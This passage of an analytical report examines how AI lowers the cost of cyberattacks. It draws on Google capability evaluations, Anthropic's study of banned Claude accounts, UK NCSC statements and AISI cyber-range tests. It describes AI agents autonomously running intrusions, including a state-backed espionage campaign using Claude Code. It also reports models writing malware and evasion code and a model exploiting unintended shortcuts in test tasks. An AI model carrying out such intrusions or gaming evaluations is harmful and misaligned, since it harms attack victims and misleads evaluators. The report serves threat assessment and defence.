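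The scores look reassuring for early 2025 when compared with the survey. Staying hidden matters mostly during installation and command and control, which together made up less than 10 per cent of the average attack's cost, so AI help with those stages could save attackers little. The model nearly always failed at exploit development, which falls largely under weaponization, the most expensive stage. The team concluded that the model could add speed and scale to attacks but would not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

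The fourth stage of the method is the least developed. Rodriguez and colleagues present the potential cost reductions as a heatmap of attacks and stages, without numerical scores. They planned to measure time to completion and the ability to repeat a task across many targets, but they report success rates. A model that solves 30 per cent of malware tasks doesn't necessarily make malware 30 per cent cheaper, because an attacker who has to check and repair everything the model writes might save nothing.

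The scores soon went out of date. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), the new model solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, though Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score of 1 is less comparable, because the test had become more lenient. The newer models could search the web and run scripts, and they had between 10 and 200 attempts at each task, only one of which had to succeed. Counting a single success is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can do a task at all, but it understates the cost of an attack. A real attacker also pays for the failed attempts, any of which might set off an alarm on a live network.

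Google had also commissioned 13 harder tasks, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google concluded that the model had passed its "alert threshold", an early warning, but had not reached its "critical capability level", at which a model would help high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Google reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, although that model had greater cyber capabilities. The zero out of 13 result is now a year old, so it doesn't show how much of an intrusion current models can carry out alone.

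These later conclusions are also less detailed than the original framework. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assesses cyber risk against a critical capability level. A single threshold helps a company decide which safeguards a model needs, but it doesn't show defenders which stage of an attack has become cheaper.

### Cheaper stages and cheaper successes

How much a cheaper stage reduces the cost of an attack depends on what the other stages cost. Suppose an attack has five stages that cost 10, 50, 10, 20 and 10, for a total of 100. If AI cuts the cost of the second stage by 90 per cent, from 50 to 5, the whole attack costs 55, and the fourth stage becomes the most expensive, at 36 per cent of the new total. Even if the second stage were free, the attack would still cost 50.

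If a stage accounts for a share *s* of an attack's cost and AI cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction *r*, the total falls by *s* × *r*. In the Google experts' survey, weaponization took 36 per cent of the average attack's cost, so a 90 per cent cut there would save 32 per cent of the total. Cutting reconnaissance by 90 per cent as well would bring the saving to about half. That is serious, but much less than the 90 per cent saving a reader would infer from a headline about either stage.

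This arithmetic treats every attack as a success. Most attempts fail, and an attacker cares about the cost of each one that works. If every attempt pays for all the stages, and success at one stage doesn't affect the odds at another, then:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ (the success rates of all the stages, multiplied together)

Suppose the same attack costs 100 per attempt, one stage works 10 per cent of the time, another works 90 per cent of the time and the rest always work. Each success then costs 100 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9), or about 1,111, on average. AI can lower that figure without making any stage cheaper to attempt. If it raises the first stage's success rate from 10 to 50 per cent, the cost per success falls fivefold, to about 222. If it raises the second stage's rate from 90 to 100 per cent, the cost falls by only a tenth, to 1,000.

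The Gemini scores should be read with the risk of detection in mind. Staying hidden takes up little of an attacker's budget, but an intruder who gets caught has wasted everything spent up to then. If attacks of a certain kind usually fail because they are detected, a model that is good at evasion could matter more than one that halves the cost of writing exploits. The survey estimated the cost of each stage in attacks that had succeeded, so it can't show how often each stage fails.

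The fivefold figure also assumes that every attempt incurs the full cost of the attack. An attacker who fails at the first stage can stop there, so improving reliability saves more late in an attack than early. Suppose a full attempt costs 100, the first stage costs 10 of that and works one time in ten, and the later stages always work. A success then takes an average of ten tries at the first stage, costing 100, plus 90 for the other stages, for a total of 190. Raising the first stage's success rate to 0.5 reduces the total to 110, a saving of 42 per cent. If the unreliable stage comes last, each failure wastes the full 100, and the same improvement cuts the cost of a success from 1,000 to 200.

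Making a tool more cheaply also saves less per target when attackers reuse the tool. Hutchins and colleagues based their case for the defender on attackers having to reuse their tools. If the stage that costs 50 is making a tool, and the attacker uses that tool on 100 targets, the stage costs 0.5 per target and the whole attack costs 50.5 per target. Cutting the cost of making the tool by 90 per cent then saves less than 1 per cent of the cost per target.

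But the cut also makes it affordable to build a new tool for each target, so that defenders have nothing familiar to recognise. This used to bring the cost per target to 100, which was worthwhile only if it roughly doubled the success rate. With AI it costs 55, and it pays off if the success rate rises by about 10 per cent, for example from 0.50 to 0.55. So the main effect of cheap weaponization might be that attacks become harder to recognise, while attackers spend almost as much as before.

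### From cheaper attacks to more attacks

A fall in cost does not automatically lead to more attacks. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, written after the DeepMind framework, starts from the current number of attacks. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000. It could be a rate-limiting step that gets steeply harder the more often attackers do it, such as finding another vulnerable company. It could also be a "thermostatic" effect, a reaction that grows with the number of attacks, such as police attention or warier victims.

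On this view, an advance in AI will significantly increase a given kind of attack if three conditions hold:

- It helps with every rate-limiting step.
- No important thermostatic effect sets in.
- It doesn't help defenders to the same degree.

A hypothetical gang shows why the word "every" matters. Each week it can send 2,000 targeted emails and break into 40 accounts, but its money launderers can handle only 10 thefts. If AI writes 20,000 emails for it, the gang still gets paid for only 10 thefts a week. The cost calculations above would miss this because they assume that an improvement at any stage helps at least a little. Laundering is also easy to overlook because neither the kill chain, which ends with actions on objectives, nor ATT&CK, whose last tactic is impact, has a stage for turning stolen data into usable money. Golden Gate Institute criticizes the DeepMind study for the same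 omission and for not considering how attackers and defenders will adjust to each other, though it calls the study far more comprehensive than its own.

The Institute has applied its conditions to two kinds of attack, one of which is flooding a service with traffic from many hijacked machines. Crude floods should grow only slightly, because easily hijacked machines and profitable unprotected targets are in limited supply, and AI does little to change that. Floods that imitate real visitors, for example by filling in a website's forms, are harder to block but have to be tailored to each site. The Institute expects more of these because AI can do the tailoring.

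For targeted phishing, the Institute finds rate-limiting steps before entry (choosing targets and persuading them) and after it (lateral movement, gaining higher permissions and finding the valuable data). It expects scams that need only a conversation with the victim to increase first, provided they can draw on a large pool of victims. Scams aimed at a few rich targets may not increase, because AI doesn't create more rich targets. Attacks that spread through a company's network should increase later, because attackers also need help with every step after entry. The Institute also mentions that a clumsy AI agent might exchange so much traffic with its controller that it reveals the intrusion.

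These forecasts rest on the Institute's judgement of each step, not on incident data. Several apply only if AI agents can carry out long series of actions reasonably reliably. Agents can now do this, so researchers should be able to start checking the forecasts against counts of attacks.

The "every rate-limiting step" condition is also too strict a test of whether attacks will increase at all. If AI cuts the cost of an attack from 100 to 55 but leaves one difficult step unchanged, some victims who were not worth attacking at 100 will be worth attacking at 55. The condition works best for predicting large increases and where a step has a fixed limit, as with the gang's launderers.

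### A bottleneck for whom?

The experts in DeepMind's survey priced each attack for a skilled Google employee. A teenager with a laptop would produce a very different list of costs, and so would an intelligence agency. Hamin and Scott (2024), in *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, therefore asked two questions about each phase of an attack. Does AI make sophisticated attackers more capable? And does it let unsophisticated ones take part, or do more? They condensed ATT&CK into a few phases and answered from the literature and a small experiment:

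| Phase | More capable sophisticated attackers? | More, or busier, unsophisticated attackers? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Maybe | Yes |
| Gaining access: social engineering | Yes | Yes |
| Gaining access: finding vulnerabilities | No, but likely to change | No |
| Gaining permissions and moving through the network | No | Maybe, if reliable enough |
| Impact | No | Maybe, if reliable enough |
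| Evading defences | No, but likely to change | No |

The answers describe the models of 2023 and early 2024. In the experiment, four people, three of whom had never written code, played hacking games with either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT helped novices produce working commands faster, but they were poorly equipped to spot fabricated output. A sample of four players can't establish much, and the model they used was GPT-3.5. The row on finding vulnerabilities is the most out of date, since less than two years later Song was describing frontier models that find zero-days for a few dollars.

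The answers have dated more than the reasons they differ between columns. In reconnaissance, a criminal short of time gains from software that collects public information about hundreds of companies. A state agency has usually chosen its target already and knows how to use existing specialist search tools and stolen databases. Hamin and Scott thought the agency would gain more only if AI could find things that ordinary searches miss in large collections of data.

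The formula for cost per success shows how large such differences can be. Suppose a novice who has got into a network succeeds at lateral movement, or moving through the network, 5 per cent of the time, and a state team succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the same AI model raises these rates to 50 and 95 per cent, the novice's cost per success falls to a tenth of what it was, while the team's falls by about 5 per cent. The novice gains more because lateral movement was their bottleneck, whereas the state already employed people who could do it.

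The reverse can also happen. A state that wants the files of one particular ministry can't switch to an easier victim, so it may need a zero-day if the ministry patches its systems promptly. A ransomware gang can look instead for a company with reused passwords. Cheaper zero-days would remove a bottleneck for the state but make little difference to the gang.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' risk thresholds mostly concern attackers with little skill, and that their frameworks generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups. Those groups could do the most harm, though the Forum thinks they may get less immediate value from AI. DeepMind's survey, by contrast, found the bottlenecks experts face, so a company that tests its model only on those bottlenecks could miss the stages at which novices usually give up.

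### The defender's side of the ledger

Even a perfect table of attackers' costs, with a column for every kind of attacker, would show uplift without showing a capability gap. If half of all attempts succeeded before AI, the attack whose cost AI cut from 100 to 55 used to cost 200 per success. If defenders then use AI to catch more intruders and the success rate drops to 25 per cent, each success costs 220, and the attacker is worse off than before. If the rate drops only to 45 per cent, each success costs about 122, and the attacker is better off. The table shows the same saving of 45 in both cases because it leaves out the success rate.

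Rodriguez and colleagues do propose using the same map to measure how much a safeguard raises an attacker's costs at each stage. That would reflect the success rates of 25 and 45 per cent, but not the defender's costs. One company might hold intruders to a 25 per cent success rate by installing a software update overnight, and another by doubling its security staff. An attacker would spend 220 per success against either company, but the second might not be able to afford the extra staff for long.

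## At which stages do real attackers use AI?

Companies that run AI models can see some of what attackers actually ask for, because the requests pass through their systems. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. For each account, the team summarised the activity, picked out the attacker behaviour in the summary and matched it to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics and 482 techniques, counting sub-techniques.

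That is about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account. Each observation therefore probably records that an account used AI for a technique, regardless of how often. If so, an account that asked for one phishing email would count the same under phishing as one that asked for thousands.

### Mostly preparation

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
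|---|---|
| Any form of defense evasion | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code so that security tools miss them | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Privilege escalation and impact | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The rows overlap because most accounts did several of these things. Disguising files and weakening security tools both counted as defense evasion in version 18. Disguising files would now fall under stealth, and weakening security tools under defense impairment. Only 84.4 per cent of accounts did anything in the old category, so at least 35 per cent must have done both.

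Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI mostly to prepare, and less once they are inside a network and have to adapt to what they find there. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact together made up only 8.7 per cent of all observations. Some techniques common in real intrusions were also rare in the data, such as attacks on company-wide login systems and the manipulation of cloud infrastructure.

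The figure for collecting data seems to contradict this, since an attacker can collect data from a machine only after getting into it. But many of these accounts probably asked for a program that would collect data later. If so, the study counts a tool under the technique it is meant to perform, even if nobody has run it. The 84.4 per cent for defense evasion probably also includes a lot of code written in advance.

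The low figure for lateral movement is hard to interpret because attackers who never get into a network have no use for help moving through it. If only a tenth of the 832 accounts had got into a network, the 54 that used AI for lateral movement would be about two-thirds of those that could have used it at that stage. The 6.5 per cent therefore doesn't show that AI is bad at lateral movement, or that attackers who reach that stage avoid using it.

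Attackers use AI a great deal for malware development, which mostly belongs to the weaponization stage of the kill chain. Experts in the Google survey thought this stage was the most expensive, but it may not be where AI saves attackers the most. Malware is an obvious thing to request from a model that writes code, and some of these attackers could have bought or downloaded a similar program.

### A score for how worrying an account is

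Guru and colleagues also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) between 0 and 100. The score combines the threat profile of whoever is behind the account, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact.

The score adds these components together. Traditional risk formulas multiply instead, typically threat × vulnerability × impact, because an attack that lacks one ingredient will fail and multiplying by zero gives zero. Guru and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to decide which accounts and techniques most deserve defenders' attention, and for that purpose a zero can hide too much. They give two examples:

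- An inexperienced user experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. There is no malicious intent, so multiplication gives a risk of zero, although the model has produced something dangerous.
- A user with obvious malicious intent builds working malware, but nobody has found a victim. Multiplication again gives zero, at the moment when a warning would be most useful.

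Adding the components can give very different accounts the same score. In a simplified version, suppose each component runs from 0 to 100 and the score is their average. An account with 0 for threat and 90 for each of the other two components scores 60, and so does an account with 60 for all three. Multiplying the components as fractions would instead give the first account 0 and the second about 22 out of 100.

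Guru and colleagues accept that ARiES doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A score of 80 also doesn't mean twice the danger of a score of 40. Despite the word "enablement", the score doesn't measure uplift, because a capable group with an important target gets points for its capability and its target even if AI added little to what it could already do.

The score is more useful for checking whether technical skill and the number of techniques an attacker uses, which investigators often judge attackers by, are good guides to risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to avoid comparing it with itself, and found that its correlation with the remaining components was only 0.28. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27. Each measure therefore accounts for only 7 or 8 per cent of the variation between accounts. In Anthropic's *What we learned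 mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The choice between chatbot, programming interface and coding agent made no measurable difference to risk. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been used by 80 per cent of the accounts.

Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high score. Accounts that used AI for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this gap may come from the scoring method. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential theft and a few other activities carry the highest risk weight. If that weight feeds into an account's score, it would raise the scores of accounts that do these things. The team dealt with this problem for technical skill but doesn't report a similar check for lateral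 movement.

### The shift between the two half-years

The share of the accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

The underlying behaviour changed much less. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed largely the same. Account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist in a network) rose by 8.9 per cent, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2 per cent. Developing malware and other capabilities fell by 12 per cent, and phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. Guru and colleagues call this a subtle shift from building tools towards working inside networks, and say less skilled attackers took part in it.

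The jump from 33 to 56 per cent in the share of accounts above the threshold could reflect a fairly small change in the typical account if many accounts scored close to the threshold. If the scores formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, adding about 6 points to every account would produce that jump.

Lateral movement alone can't explain the jump. If each half of the year had 416 accounts, the rise would be about 94 extra accounts at medium risk or above. Only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement in the whole year. Even if all of them were in the second half, and none would otherwise have reached medium risk, they would make up little more than half of the increase.

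Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For better detection alone to raise the share from 33 to 56 per cent, riskier accounts would have had to become about two and a half times more likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a large change in half a year, so better detection probably explains some of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it.

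### Who is missing from the sample

The study leaves out attackers who didn't use Claude, those Anthropic didn't notice, and those whose records weren't detailed enough to map.

Attackers who use another company's model, or run an open one on their own machines, don't appear at all, though they may be an important group. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said in November 2026 that the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. He said older open models, such as the Chinese DeepSeek, work well enough for many of them. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one of Loui's cases, an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without saying how to look for one. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and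 exploited a flaw in the way a website handled database queries.

Careful attackers are also more likely to escape notice, for example by spreading their work over several accounts so that each looks harmless. This would make the sample less skilled than attackers in general. The requirement for detail probably raises the number of techniques in the sample, though, because somebody banned after two malicious requests left little to map. The typical misuser of AI may therefore use fewer than 16 techniques.

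Guru and colleagues report that a growing number of attackers use AI. But they chose these 832 accounts from a larger number of bans, so the sample can't show whether the total grew. A repeat of the study would also be hard to compare with this one, because Anthropic has since expanded its detection to catch the techniques that go with high scores. It would probably find more risky accounts even if attackers behaved as before.

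Government agencies see a different set of attackers. In October 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, said groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models for purposes including evading detection, reconnaissance and processing stolen data, according to Newswav's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*. Evasion was also the most common tactic among the Claude accounts. Neither the kill chain nor ATT&CK has an obvious category for processing stolen data, which happens on the attacker's own machines after exfiltration. AI may save a spy agency that steals millions of documents more time by reading them than by helping to steal them.

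### The espionage campaign and orchestration

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had the maximum ARiES score of 100. A state-sponsored group used Claude Code against targets around the world and compromised government and critical-infrastructure organisations in several countries. Yet the group used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used comparable numbers of techniques and tactics, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

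Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration. The attackers connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools and had it carry out reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and exfiltration. The agent decided what to do next and which data to take, and people stepped in only at a few key moments. Most of the other attackers in the study mainly had the model write code or other material that they then used themselves.

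ATT&CK has entries for the separate actions in such a campaign, but when Guru and colleagues wrote, it had none for an agent that selects and connects them. Suppose two intrusions use the same 30 techniques. In one, a five-person team spends two weeks in a single company's network. In the other, an agent does the same work in a day, in twenty companies at once. An analyst would map both to the same 30 ATT&CK entries. But a security team that needs two days to act on an alert could interrupt the first intrusion and would be too late for the second.

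Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing ones and describe autonomous decision-making. This seems better than adding orchestration as another technique, because ATT&CK's techniques describe what an attacker does, whereas orchestration concerns who decides on each step and how fast. Anthropic could see that an agent was making decisions because it ran the model. A victim sees a login or a copied file, which looks the same whether a person or an agent chose it, and has to guess from signs such as the speed of the attack. Labelling a whole campaign with how fast it moved and how much a human directed it would let analysts distinguish the two intrusions above.

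Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was discussing the question with MITRE. MITRE does not appear to have answered the proposal publicly. Its October release of ATT&CK added AI-enabled techniques and the AI-assisted breach in Mexico, but these additions may be unrelated to the talks.

### Two statements from the NCSC

The NCSC learns about attacks mainly from organisations that report them, so it can check whether attackers' increased use of AI has led to more attacks. In November 2026, it gave two answers that seem to conflict.

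The NCSC published its annual review on 3 November. Software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, sometimes hundreds in one update, and officials took this as a sign that AI was changing the field. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. On 24 November, three NCSC officials wrote that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

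Dates explain part of the difference. The annual review covers the year to 31 August 2026, in which the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The rise began after that year ended. But the dates can't explain all of the difference, because by 3 November the rise had been under way for up to two months, and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was still predicting an unprecedented increase in incidents in the coming months.

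The two statements also seem to measure different things. The earlier one compares exploitation with the large number of newly discovered flaws. The later one is about attacks that used AI, and the officials stressed that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. Both can be true if attackers have not exploited most of the new flaws but have used agents to try old weaknesses on many more targets.

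The NCSC's chief technology officer supports this reading in his weekly notes. In *CTO at NCSC Summary* on 14 November, Whitehouse (2026) described attacks by AI agents as fast and large in scale, but aimed at simple and well-understood vulnerabilities, and called this "the new normal" for background activity on the internet. A week later, he again described the activity as unsophisticated but high in volume and pace. He was therefore writing about the increase at least ten days before the statement of 24 November.

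A rise in AI-assisted attacks also does not by itself show that attacks are rising overall. If a gang that used to scan for targets with an ordinary program now uses an AI agent, the number of AI-assisted attacks goes up but the total stays the same. The new tools are also easy to recognise, which would make AI's share of attacks more visible than it was a year ago. Still, the NCSC describes outages and compromised systems at organisations in several sectors, so the change probably involves more than a switch of tools.

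These tools are "agentic offensive frameworks", which developers originally made for authorised attacks on a client's own systems. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model plans a series of steps, runs ordinary security tools against the target, reads the results and chooses the next step. The weaknesses they find include passwords that programmers left in published code, default passwords, missing authentication and badly configured systems. One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

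According to the NCSC, the agents' tools give a typical attacker no new capabilities. Attackers have gained speed, persistence and low cost, because they can combine the frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In the terms of Rodriguez and colleagues, this is mainly throughput uplift. An agent tries every entry point and every password it finds, and adjusts immediately when an attempt fails. An agent may also give beginners capability uplift, since the attacker in Loui's Argentinian case gave no instructions on how to find a way in. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous within a year, as Geller (2026) reported in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*.

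The agents also help defenders by being easy to detect, because they send a lot of traffic and interact with anything they find, although the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. But threat analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build new software for each operation, which makes them harder to identify by their tools. Hutchins and colleagues based their optimism in 2011 on attackers having to reuse tools, and the analysts' accounts are early evidence that this constraint is weakening.

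The attacks the NCSC describes are concentrated in the first steps of an intrusion, whereas the Claude accounts were moving towards the later ones. Again, the observers can see different things. An organisation that reports an incident can often see repeated attempts on its public systems, but it may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent took over afterwards. The NCSC says that both happened.

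### Why old flaws are enough

Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers, who will take any victim that pays, don't need zero-days, the focus of much of the alarm about AI and hacking. These attackers want easy money and avoid extra work unless forced to do it. Flaws that are years old still get them into plenty of companies, so they have little reason to have a model look for new ones. In September 2026, Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days, although there was good evidence of attackers using AI for phishing, cloning websites and some parts of live operations.

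The NCSC's figures fit this argument well. Most successful attacks in its review year used known flaws, stolen credentials or social engineering (deceiving people). In large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote-access service. Even state-linked groups often got in because victims had not installed an available patch in time.

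Exploiting vulnerabilities has overtaken using stolen credentials as the most common way in, according to Verizon's 2026 report. It accounted for 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent the year before, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are using more zero-days, because they can also exploit N-days. They could simply be reaching unpatched machines sooner.

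Sanabria's argument doesn't apply to a state that needs to get into one particular, well-defended target. Zero-day use is also hard to observe, since victims may never learn how an intruder got in. The argument also depends on the supply of old flaws. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does a lot of damage but clears the undergrowth. If attacks and AI-assisted patching remove most of the old flaws, opportunistic attackers will have to work harder, and by then a zero-day may cost them very little. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the entire job.

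This makes the models' most impressive skills a poor guide to current harm. A company that has left a default password on a public server is exposed to attack by an agent running a cheap open model. The company would stop that attack by changing the password, and would gain little from keeping the best frontier models away from attackers.

### The outlook to 2028

In an earlier assessment that looked ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. The reports since September 2026 are broadly what it predicted. Its new assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the horizon to 2028, and the annual review contains several judgements for the same period:

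- It is highly likely that a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028.
- It is highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then.
- China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and highly likely has the intent to do so.

The NCSC's assessments use phrases such as "highly likely" for fixed ranges of probability, which makes them clearer than most forecasts, but they describe the predicted events less clearly. A single ransomware attack would make the first judgement true, even if such attacks remained rare. "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that queries a model while it runs, or malware that somebody wrote with AI. The second definition would be easy to meet, since two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study were already using AI to develop malware.

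In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them operate at larger scale. In June, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency said that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. By November 2026, it was already reporting something similar.

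The agency's view of who will benefit depends on the period. David Chismon, who co-wrote the November statement, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The annual review predicts that defenders will keep the structural advantage, because they control their own systems and can change them, but only if they invest in using it. An organisation that still has unpatched servers in 2028 will not have benefited from that advantage.

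## How much of an intrusion can AI carry out alone?

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an AI agent linked the steps of an intrusion, but people still made a few key decisions. To find out how far an agent gets without human help, researchers use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing an attack or a defence from start to finish. The most detailed public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after their release.

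### Why a chain needs its own test

Most cyber benchmarks give a model one self-contained problem at a time. In the February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, an AISI researcher explained that the institute began the same way, partly because it often had only a short time with a model before release and automated tasks used that time well. But a high score on separate problems doesn't show that a model can combine the skills they test. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved nearly all of Google's hard single tasks but none of the tasks that simulated a complete attack.

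Part of the reason is that the chance of failing somewhere grows with the number of steps. Suppose an intrusion has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90 per cent of the time. If failures are independent and any failure ends the attempt, the model completes all ten steps about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). With 32 steps, the figure is about 3 per cent. To complete 32 steps half the time, a model needs to succeed at each one about 98 per cent of the time.

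The answer depends heavily on how the failures occur and what follows them. In every row below, the model's first try at a step works 90 per cent of the time on average:

| What happens over ten steps | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent, and any failure ends the attempt | 35% |
| Nine steps always work and one never does | 0% |
| One run in ten goes wrong from the start, and the others go perfectly | 90% |
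| Failures are independent, and the model gets a second try at each failed step | 90% |
| The same, but defenders notice half of the failures and remove the intruder | 57% |

Recovering from errors helps an AI agent a lot, but only if the errors don't get it detected. On a cyber range without defenders, an agent can fail as often as its budget allows, so the results will tend to overstate how often the same agent would succeed against a company that monitors its network.

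### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from internal reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so in the ransomware example, the test would begin after the intruder had logged in as the employee.

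Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

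The first version of Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level single tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. It was therefore much better at hard single tasks than at finishing a chain, although the tests also differ in other ways.

If three of the ten runs completed all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the seven failed runs averaged about 18. If every step were equally difficult and each run had a 30 per cent chance of finishing, failed runs would have stopped after about 12 steps on average. The harder steps therefore probably come later in the chain, though ten runs are too few to be sure.

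Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, stalled earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested by July 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the runs whether models stall because they lack the skill for a particular step or because they lose track of a long plan. The difference affects the mapping because a missing skill belongs to one stage of the attack, whereas weak planning holds a model back at every stage and has no category of its own in the kill chain or ATT&CK.

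A second AISI range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Running a model on these ranges costs far less than hiring an expert. AISI allowed each run up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. At the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, 20 hours of an expert's time would cost roughly $5,000. This comparison overstates the models' advantage, because the expert would presumably finish and none of these three models did.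 DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest, got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older.

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

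### How fast the capability is growing

Two ranges were too few to calculate a growth rate, so AISI estimates one from its separate tasks. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, and has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, here 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

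In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The change raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether their results were a one-off jump or part of a faster trend.

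Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten professional security experts and estimated that offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software tasks in general, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Lyptus and AISI both use METR's type of measure, so their estimates are not fully independent, but they use different tasks.

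AISI's tasks are also becoming too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so AISI can't use the suite to measure how much further the model's horizon extends. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

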